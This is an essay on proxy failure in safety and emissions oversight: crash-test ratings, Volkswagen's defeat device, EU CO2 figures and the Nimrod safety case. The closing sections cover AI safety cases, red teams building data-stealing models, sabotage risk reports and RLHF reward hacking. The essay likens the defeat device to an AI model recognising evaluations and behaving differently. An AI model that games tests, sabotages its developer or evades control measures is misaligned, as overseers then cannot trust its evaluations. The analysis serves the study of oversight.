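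The driver-side small overlap test had an effectiveness of 20% for belted occupants and 25% for unbelted ones, and it saved an estimated 3,600 lives or so by 2024. Together, the Institute's front, side and roof tests saved an estimated 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Analyzing belted and unbelted occupants together would have given a total of 52,937. Differences in belt use probably explain part of the gap, but the lower figure also omits deaths where the records do not show whether the person wore a belt.

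These numbers depend on the assumption that the share of good cars would not have changed without IIHS. Makers might have strengthened their cars anyway, perhaps in response to government tests. Schumacher and colleagues compared only cars with certain safety features to reduce this problem, but they did not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. IIHS researchers produced both studies, so the Institute was evaluating its own programme.

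### Rating the passenger's side

In October 2017 IIHS began to rate passenger-side protection, using a test nearly identical to the driver-side one but with the impact on the right and dummies in both front seats. A car now needed a good or acceptable rating in this test to win the Institute's highest award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports the first results, with ten cars rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. Every car's structure was rated acceptable or better, and the most common problem was now the airbags. Mueller thought some manufacturers had responded to the 2016 study, in which IIHS had warned that it might add the test. However, the 2017 results are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, because the 2016 study tested small SUVs.

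Some models took longer. In April 2018, CBS News' *Ford Escape safety rating "poor" for new crash tests* reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, but the Escape earned a poor one. Ford replied that the car had top marks in government-style tests in four markets and that it expected the 2020 model to do well. Two months later, Fortune (2018) reported poor results for the Ford Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee. The Explorer was also rated only marginal on the driver's side, so one-sided design does not fully explain its poor result.

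After Toyota redesigned the RAV4 for 2019, intrusion at the lower hinge pillar on the passenger's side fell from about 16 inches to about 2, and IIHS's *2019 Toyota RAV4* page lists a good rating for both sides. IIHS lets carmakers submit their own test results for some ratings and occasionally audits them. Toyota's measurement at that pillar differed from IIHS's by less than half an inch. By 2023, nearly every car that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

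The passenger-side rating clearly led to better car structures, but the evidence does not yet show a large reduction in deaths. In the only published estimate, Schumacher and colleagues find that the rating had saved 185 lives by 2024, with an effectiveness of only 3% for belted occupants and 16% for unbelted ones. A small number is unsurprising, since the rating is recent and many passenger seats are empty. The calculation also appears to count deaths among everyone in the front row, most of whom are drivers, which would hide part of any benefit to passengers.

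### The back seat

The original moderate overlap test also had a gap, because its only dummy sat in the driver's seat. Over the years, manufacturers added airbags and better belts in the front but often not in the rear. Front belts typically tighten at the start of a crash, then let out some webbing to reduce the force on the chest. In 2022, fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the rear.

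Rear passengers were once much less likely to die in these crashes than people in the front, because the main danger was that the front of the cabin would collapse. In cars of the 2007 model year or later, belted rear passengers have a 46% higher risk of death than belted people in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). The Institute attributes this difference to safety improvements in the front that the back did not keep up with. The figure compares the two rows, so it does not show that the back seat became more dangerous.

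In December 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. It kept the speed, overlap and barrier the same. All 15 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings in the original test. In the new test, two were good, one was acceptable, three were marginal and nine were poor. All 15 cabins held up well, and the differences came mainly from how the rear belts and airbags restrained the second dummy.

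IIHS again used its awards to press for changes, requiring a good result in the updated test even for the lower 2026 award (IIHS, 2026). By March, 63 vehicles had qualified. None was a minivan, although families buy minivans to carry children in the back. Makers can sometimes fix the problem without a full redesign. Potter reports in *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS's Updated Crash Test* that the Nissan Kicks went from poor to good after Nissan changed the rear seats and belts on cars built after June 2026. Audi also modified the rear belts of its Q3, but the lap belt still slipped off the dummy's pelvis and the car's rating stayed poor.

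IIHS found both the small overlap problem and the back-seat problem by studying people hurt in real crashes, which makers could not design around as they could a published test. This method is slow because cars must be on the road for years before enough people have crashed in them. The passenger-side study was faster because IIHS could run a held-out test, crashing existing cars in a way their makers had not prepared for. Once IIHS turned that test into a rating, makers could design for it too.

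## Diesel cars that recognised the emissions test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars checked whether a laboratory emissions test was under way and weakened the exhaust controls when it was not. Unlike the one-sided crash structures, the cars behaved differently because of the test. This is test recognition, which also occurs when an AI model detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour in response.

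### Driving on rollers

Regulators want cars to pollute little wherever people drive them. Their proxy is the pollution that a car emits in a laboratory before the model goes on sale. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published second-by-second schedule of speeds while instruments collect the exhaust. The main American schedule, FTP-75, imitates about 11 miles of mostly city driving. Because every model follows the same schedule, regulators can repeat results and compare cars.

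FTP-75 includes no hard acceleration and no air conditioning. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes two supplementary schedules that cover these, one for aggressive driving and one for hot weather. They made the proxy more representative of real driving, but carmakers knew these schedules in advance too.

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in the heat of an engine. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways and can worsen asthma. In the atmosphere, NOx also helps form ozone and fine particles, and long exposure to fine particles raises the risk of dying from heart or lung disease. The American limit for the Volkswagen cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre, on the FTP-75 test.

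### What full emission control costs

A diesel engine runs with excess air, so the catalyst that cleans petrol exhaust cannot remove its NOx. Volkswagen used two other devices. A lean NOx trap stores the gas on a catalyst, and the engine must periodically burn extra fuel to clear the trap. Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, where it converts NOx into nitrogen and water.

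Clearing the trap often enough uses fuel and can produce more soot, which wears out the particle filter sooner. A urea system that removes more NOx empties its tank faster, so the owner must refill it more often or the maker must fit a bigger tank. Slides by CAFEE (2019), the vehicle emissions centre at West Virginia University, describe the engineering problem as a balance between emissions, operating cost, engine cost and warranty claims.

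Buyers notice the fuel bill, the price and the repairs, but they cannot tell how much NOx their car emits. A maker that controlled NOx only during tests could therefore get the same official approval as an honest competitor while selling a cheaper and more convenient car.

### Volkswagen's two calibrations

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation, a formal allegation that the company had broken the Clean Air Act. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint announcement by the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), says the notice covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. About 482,000 of these cars were in the United States.

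The notice describes software in the engine's control computer that worked in two steps. It first inferred whether the car was being tested, using signals that included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer, and the speed follows a published schedule. Air pressure hardly changes in a laboratory, but it falls as a car climbs a hill.

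If the signals matched the federal test, the computer ran what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", under which the car met the limit. At all other times it ran a "road calibration" that made the NOx trap or the urea system less effective. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard in this mode. Such software is a defeat device under American law, which prohibits it.

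The cars therefore had the equipment to meet the limit, at least on the test schedule, and Volkswagen chose when to use it. Running the official test more often would not have exposed this. Repetition averages out random error, but the Volkswagens' laboratory results contained little of it, and the cars would have kept passing. Each pass accurately showed how the car behaved on FTP-75 but gave no evidence about the road calibration. A fixed and predictable test supports a conclusion about ordinary use only when the product cannot distinguish the test from ordinary use or its maker has no reason to treat them differently.

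### Three cars on Californian roads

European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit for NOx on certain roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to know how diesel cars performed under the stricter American standards. It hired the West Virginia team, which had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

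Thompson and colleagues chose three cars that differed in exhaust system or maker and checked that none had a recorded fault. They fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car is moving, and compared its readings with those of laboratory instruments. They drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, covering motorways, city traffic and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Separately, California's regulators tested two of the three cars on rollers.

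The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. They were a Jetta and a Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5.

| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx on rollers (limit about 0.04 g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Lean NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km |
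| Volkswagen Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km |
| BMW X5 | Urea | At or below it, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The road tests began with a warm engine, while FTP-75 includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. That difference should have made the road results lower than the laboratory ones. Yet the Passat averaged six times the limit on the long trip, about sixteen times its own laboratory result. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

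These results did not prove fraud. The BMW also exceeded the limit tenfold on the mountain road, and urea systems work less well when the exhaust is cool, as in slow traffic. The team warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. But it was hard to explain why the two Volkswagens were clean on rollers and far over the limit on most roads, even with warm engines and no faults.

When California's regulators investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. The regulators tested the updated cars and found only a small improvement. They and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the cars' emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed the cars to recognise the emissions test. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act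 violations* reports that the second calibration was present in three generations of the engine, including the newest, which had an improved urea system.

The West Virginia study worked as a held-out test because Volkswagen had not prepared its software for those routes. The study also cost very little compared with what it uncovered. Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in 11 million cars worldwide, and by July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

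*Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the cars' excess NOx from 2008 to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. The study multiplied the excess emissions per kilometre by the distance driven, modelled how the pollution spread, and applied known relationships between exposure and mortality. Europeans bought far more diesels, and Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated that the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Nobody can identify the individual victims, and the totals depend heavily on the assumed effect of small increases in pollution.

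### Legal ways to do better in the laboratory

Diesel cars from other makers also emitted more NOx on the road than the limits allowed. ICCT (2014) combined data from 15 diesel cars, including the three American ones, over 97 trips and 6,400 km. On average, they emitted about seven times the European limit. Some of that excess was probably lawful. European rules forbid defeat devices but let a maker reduce emission control in certain conditions, for example to protect the engine from damage. Makers and their critics disagree about how broad this exception is.

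In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on the first stage of a very large case about this question against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the judge examined 20 sample cars and rejected most of the main accusations, although she found some fault. In October the court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). A large difference between road and laboratory emissions is therefore a reason to investigate a carmaker, but it does not establish that the carmaker cheated.

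Carbon dioxide targets are a better example of legal optimisation. The European Union sets each maker a target for the average CO2 emissions of its new cars and judges compliance by laboratory results. A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so a gap between laboratory and road figures for one also appears in the other. Until 2017 the laboratory test used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which had gentle acceleration and long periods of standing still. Makers could test a car with a fully charged battery and low-resistance tyres. They also had good reason to fit systems that switch the engine off at a standstill, which save fuel in real traffic but save more in a test with so much idling.

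*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, an ICCT report by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), tracks the gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions over two decades. Its longest data series comes from a website where German drivers record their mileage and fuel purchases. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

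Suppose that a model's official figure fell by 29% over those years, from 170 to 120 g/km. If the gap between its official and on-road emissions was average at both dates, its emissions on the road would have fallen by only 7%, from 177 to 164 g/km.

Volkswagen's software does not explain the growing CO2 gap. It weakened NOx control on the road, which tends to save fuel and would have narrowed the gap. Drivers do use more fuel than a gentle laboratory schedule implies, but that alone would produce a roughly constant gap. Buyers and regulators could correct for a constant gap by adding the usual percentage, just as the foundation in the first section could discount its trial results, but that correction is unreliable when the gap grows every year and differs between models.

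### A new cycle, road tests and fuel monitors

In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and gives makers less freedom in preparing the car. The gap shrank to about 8% for cars registered in 2018. It then grew again, reaching 14% by 2022 in the analysis by Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), an earlier ICCT study. The WLTP was a better proxy than the NEDC, but makers now had a new test to design for.

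Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a device that records their total fuel use and distance. Garages and inspectors read the data, and some makers collect them wirelessly. According to the European Environment Agency (EEA), the European Commission compares these records with the laboratory values to check whether the WLTP remains representative. The EEA's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

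Fuel monitors avoid the problem of a predictable schedule because they record whatever driving the owners do. The check is imperfect because the sample is not random and carmakers supply much of the data. The sample covers only 13% of the non-plug-in cars registered in 2023. The results for 2021 also changed as more data arrived. In its first report, the Commission put the gap at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz and colleagues used a much larger sample, weighted the results by registrations, and found gaps of about 18% and 17%.

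The monitors show a larger gap than the drivers' website, where Díaz and colleagues now find a gap of 11% to 12% for recent years. The website attracts mainly private owners and misses company cars, so the monitors probably represent the whole fleet better. In both sources, the gap has increased slightly since 2021.

A fuel monitor would not have caught Volkswagen, because it does not measure NOx. Portable instruments can measure NOx on the road. European officials were already drafting a road test that used them when the scandal broke, and from September 2017 new models had to pass it. The tester drives in ordinary traffic, within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so software can no longer recognise the test from a known sequence of speeds. At first, cars were allowed to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road. The EU later lowered this to 1.43 times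 and then to 1.1. Roadside measurements in European cities have found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones.

NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that, within days of its notice, the US EPA told makers it would add checks for defeat devices and stop relying exclusively on laboratory tests. It did not tell them what the new checks would be. A maker cannot easily verify its own compliance with a test it has never seen. The EPA limited this problem by keeping the published limit and schedules for certification and using the unannounced tests to look for cars that behaved differently outside the certification tests.

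### Plug-in hybrids

The largest remaining gap concerns plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that owners can charge from the mains as well as a petrol or diesel engine. Their official value depends on an assumption about how people use them. In simplified form it is

C = U × C₁ + (1 − U) × C₂,

where C₁ is the car's emissions while it runs mainly on the battery, C₂ is its emissions once the battery is empty, and U is the utility factor, the share of the distance that regulators assume people drive mainly on the battery. U is higher for cars with a longer electric range.

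A plug-in hybrid might emit nothing on battery power and 190 g/km with the engine. If U, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery, is 87%, the official value is about 25 g/km. If the owner drives only a quarter of the distance on the battery, the car emits about 143 g/km, almost six times the official value. The whole error can come from U, even if the laboratory measured both C₁ and C₂ correctly.

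A quarter is a realistic share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, which summarises a study of about a million cars, gives low electric driving as the main reason plug-in hybrids burn three to five times as much fuel as the official values imply. They average 5.9 litres per 100 km in real use, compared with about 7 for conventional cars.

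Data from the fuel monitors show how fast the gap between real and official emissions has grown. The percentages below, from Díaz and colleagues, are the excess over the official value, so 401% means real emissions were about five times that value.

| Year of registration | Cars without a plug | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The gap was larger still in 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), reports average emissions of 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the official test, compared with 138 and 28 a year earlier. The official value improved by about 15% while real emissions rose by 5%, a clear case of proxy failure. T&E wants to end the favourable treatment of plug-in hybrids, but its figures come from EU monitoring of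 220,000 vehicles and continue the trend that Díaz and colleagues found.

Longer electric ranges probably explain part of the divergence. A bigger battery raises U and so lowers the official value, even if the owner doesn't charge the car more often and the manufacturer deceives no one.

The error also affects climate policy that relies on these values. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average for new European cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Fully electric cars account for most of the real reduction. Among other cars, including plug-in hybrids, the official average fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%.

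Regulators know how to correct U because the monitors record how people drive. The EU had planned to do so in two stages, in 2025 and around the start of 2027. But on 28 November 2026, one day before the second update was due, the Commission announced that it would postpone that update until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission argued that the delay gives makers time to invest and encourages longer ranges (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). Germany's car industry association welcomed the delay. A longer range makes more electric driving possible, but the growing gap suggests that many owners do not use the extra range.

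EU governments and the European Parliament can still object to the postponement. If it stands, carmakers will be able to count these cars towards their CO2 targets using emissions values that the EU's own monitoring has shown to be several times too low.

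## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

Injury rates, crash ratings and emissions figures are measurements, but sometimes an organisation relies on an expert's judgement that something is safe, and the expert's approval becomes the proxy. In Britain, approval of dangerous equipment often depends on a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people preparing it list the hazards, such as fuel touching a hot surface, and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. They also explain what keeps each risk low and cite supporting tests or records.

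This approach puts much of the work on the people who build or run the system. One reason, according to Kelly's *Safety Cases* (2011), is that developers know more about their products than regulators do. British rules first required safety cases for major industrial hazards in 1984, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The Ministry of Defence made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

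### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft, derived from the Comet airliner, that entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Soon after it refuelled in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that they turned towards Kandahar airfield but could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

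The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Review traced the fire to three design decisions. Around 1969 the manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carries hot air from one engine to another so that the crew can restart an engine in flight. The manufacturer's successor added a branch to feed a cooling system around 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment around 1989. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could now run down to a pipe at about 400 degrees.

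Enemy forces nearby cut short the investigation at the crash site. Photographs and recording equipment survived, but most of the wreckage later disappeared, and the source of the fuel remains uncertain. The Review identifies an overflow as the most likely source and a leaking fuel coupling as the next most likely. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But the Review concluded with certainty that the hot duct ignited the fuel. Either source of fuel would have been dangerous only because of the duct, and a competent safety case should have dealt with that hazard.

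### How the safety case was made

The RAF's safety case for the Nimrod took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the last was done by the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry's unit responsible for the fleet. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

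According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards it had left unresolved. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

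QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully. It had left a fairly junior civilian to manage the task with little supervision.

The project team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". A risk rating combines severity with likelihood, so a catastrophic hazard can look acceptable if the assessors think it improbable enough. According to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and that the grade should have been higher.

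In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call", but the team did not consider what the rupture meant for the safety case.

The Review also says that the safety case "missed the key dangers". For H73 this is slightly misleading, because BAE Systems' analysts had listed the hazard. But nobody assessed it properly, and the people who approved the work did not notice. A careful reader of the reports would have seen that H73 and many other hazards were unresolved.

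### What an unread approval is worth

The safety case was meant to find dangerous flaws so that engineers could fix them, and the proxy for this was a finished document that a reviewer would accept. Meeting the proxy usually also meets the goal when the reviewer reads closely and the writers expect to find flaws. Neither condition held on the Nimrod, because almost everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

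Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe has no reason to look hard for hazards, since a thorough search would cost money and probably confirm what everybody believed. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the Review found that what really mattered to BAE Systems' chief airworthiness engineer was "producing an impressive-looking set of reports on time". The Review compares the work to archaeology, because the people doing it collected old design documents as proof of safety instead of looking for gaps. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew most about the aircraft's condition, but they took no part in the safety case and few knew that it existed.

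The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so for most of those years the aircraft had not carried the full combination of hazards. The RAF also flew its Nimrods more intensively from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, as the fleet aged.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how much an approval can tell a manager. Suppose that one in five aircraft types has a serious hidden hazard. A careful reviewer rejects 80% of the safety cases for hazardous types and, by mistake, 10% of those for sound ones. After one approval, the chance that the aircraft has a serious hazard is

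(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Who approved the safety case | Chance of a serious hazard |
|---|---|
| A reviewer who approves everything | 20% |
| One careful reviewer | 5% |
| One careful reviewer, and another who trusts the first | 5% |
| Two careful reviewers who judge independently | 1% |

The approvals from QinetiQ and the project team added almost nothing to the Nimrod safety case, because both relied on BAE Systems, which relied on the aircraft's flying record. The case therefore did not belong in the bottom row of the table, even though it involved three organisations, including an independent adviser. Even two reviewers who read every page would do worse than the bottom row if both began by assuming the aircraft was safe, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

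A proxy can fail in this way under very little optimisation pressure. BAE Systems only had to submit a plausible set of reports, while Volkswagen had to write software to get past the emissions test.

Effort substitution made matters worse. The ministry's logistics organisation had set itself the goal of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, concludes that this goal and constant reorganisation distracted Baber and a senior colleague from the safety case. A former senior RAF officer told the Review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Managers could easily see savings and finished paperwork, but could not easily see the state of the equipment. The same was true at Texas City, where staff marked safety actions as complete without fixing the fault.

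### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages this failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she opposes basing regulation on safety cases. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on an engineers' mailing list that is apparently also by Leveson, summarises the argument. It says that people asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, which is called confirmation bias, and that reviewers have the same bias. The post also doubts that regulators can have the expertise to judge every argument on its merits. It therefore prefers prescriptive rules, which tell engineers what to do based on past accidents.

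The safety-case specialists Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep out.

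Accident statistics have not settled whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson's paper states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson questions that statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims the opposite: major accidents kept happening in the North Sea until safety cases were introduced, and then stopped. Both comparisons are weak, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, and a run of years without a disaster is the same sort of evidence that reassured the people responsible for the Nimrod.

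The better argument for safety cases is that rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. Zotov describes an apparently sensible regulation that prevented an offshore operator from concentrating its limited water supply where it would have done most good. A rule against hot pipes near possible fuel leaks would have protected XV230 better than the safety case did, but somebody would have had to think of it and apply it to an aircraft whose designers had modified it twice. Rules leave less to the reviewer's judgement. The writer of another message on the mailing list says that, in Leveson's view, strong prescription reduces the effort of review. The writer thinks that all safety work needs strong review anyway, and that the two views are compatible.

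Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Review recommended keeping them under the name "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The armed forces and their regulator would write these documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and would keep them short and easy to understand. The Review drew on advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to point out any risks that are not controlled. Kelly also warned that projects often lack anyone with the skill to challenge the argument.

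People are more likely to read a shorter document, but a reviewer can approve ten pages without scrutiny as easily as a thousand. The proposals most relevant to the Nimrod's failure bring in people with a reason to look for hazards, such as the crews who fly in the aircraft.

Much of this advice was already available when work on the Nimrod safety case began. At the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported from 2001, a railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice.

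### What changed in British military aviation

The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) in a statement issued in December 2009. In April 2010 it set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It also made named senior officers, called Duty Holders, responsible for the risks of flying.

The regulator did not adopt the new name. Its manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses "safety case", but it makes the operator, "who understands the system", responsible for identifying and managing the risks. The UK Ministry of Defence's general procedure for safety cases, in the version effective from July 2024, has sections on approving assumptions and on what to do if the case concludes that the system is not safe enough, an outcome that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case hardly considered.

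These are changes to rules, and it is harder to tell whether the new safety cases find more hazards. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, mentions one later test. In 2016 the RAF grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious wiring problems, which reportedly included a fire risk. The RAF did better than in 2006 because it acted before anyone was hurt. But an inspection found the fault, not a safety case, and speakers at a seminar the following year were still discussing poor wiring maintenance. Aerossurance praised the RAF's response but said that the problems raised doubts about progress since 2006.

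*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, published on a campaigning website, argues that Haddon-Cave wrongly dated the decline in airworthiness to 1998 and ignored audits that traced it to a 1987 policy. It also defends Baber on the grounds that he should have inherited a continuously updated safety case but instead had to commission one.

The Review contains some support for the earlier date. It quotes an RAF report of July 1998 that already described low staffing, declining experience and too few serviceable aircraft, and that cited safety surveys from the previous two years. Because the cuts that began in 1998 cannot have caused problems that existed before them, the critics have a reasonable case that the Review blamed too much on the officers in charge after 1998. However, an earlier decline does not explain why the reviewers of 2004 approved reports they had not read.

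### Safety cases for AI

AI developers and government researchers have since borrowed the method. An AI safety case is an argument that a company can train, use or release a particular model with acceptable risk. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches certain dangerous levels of capability.

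Some of the proposals include a search for faults. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), developed with Britain's AI Security Institute, outlines an argument that an AI agent inside a company will not steal sensitive data. The evidence comes from a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards by deliberately building models that try to steal the data. The developer measures how often these models succeed. This deals with confirmation bias better than the Nimrod's safety case did, because the red team succeeds by finding a weakness. The argument still depends on the red team being skilled enough and on the safeguards working as well in real use as in the test, and the sketch lists both as claims that the developer must defend.

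Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), also at the Institute, take a similar approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They set out an argument that a model is honest and identify the research problems that must be solved before anyone could rely on that argument. Stating the gaps openly is the opposite of what happened at the Nimrod handover, though it is easier in a research paper than in a document that a product launch depends on.

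In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, which was already in use. The report argued that the risk of the model deliberately undermining its users or developer was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic included two reviews, one by an internal team that had not written the report and one by METR, an independent evaluator. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning, so it had evidently read the report, whereas QinetiQ had not read the Nimrod safety case. Anthropic published another such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

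These reviews make approval without reading less likely, but they do not give the reviewer the power to refuse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, five months before it published the report.

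## AI models trained on human approval

On the Nimrod, approval by a few experts was used as a proxy for safety. Developers of AI chatbots also use approval as a proxy, but they collect thousands of judgements and train a model to get more favourable ones. Their goal is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for example, says ChatGPT should help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". No program can check whether an answer did that, but a person can say which of two answers seems better.

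### The training loop

The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Then the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer.

A reward model learns from these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict which answer people will pick. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

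1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers to new requests. Nobody has to read these answers, so the optimisation pressure can be far greater than if people judged each one.

Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from where it started. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective as

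average reward − λ × KL,

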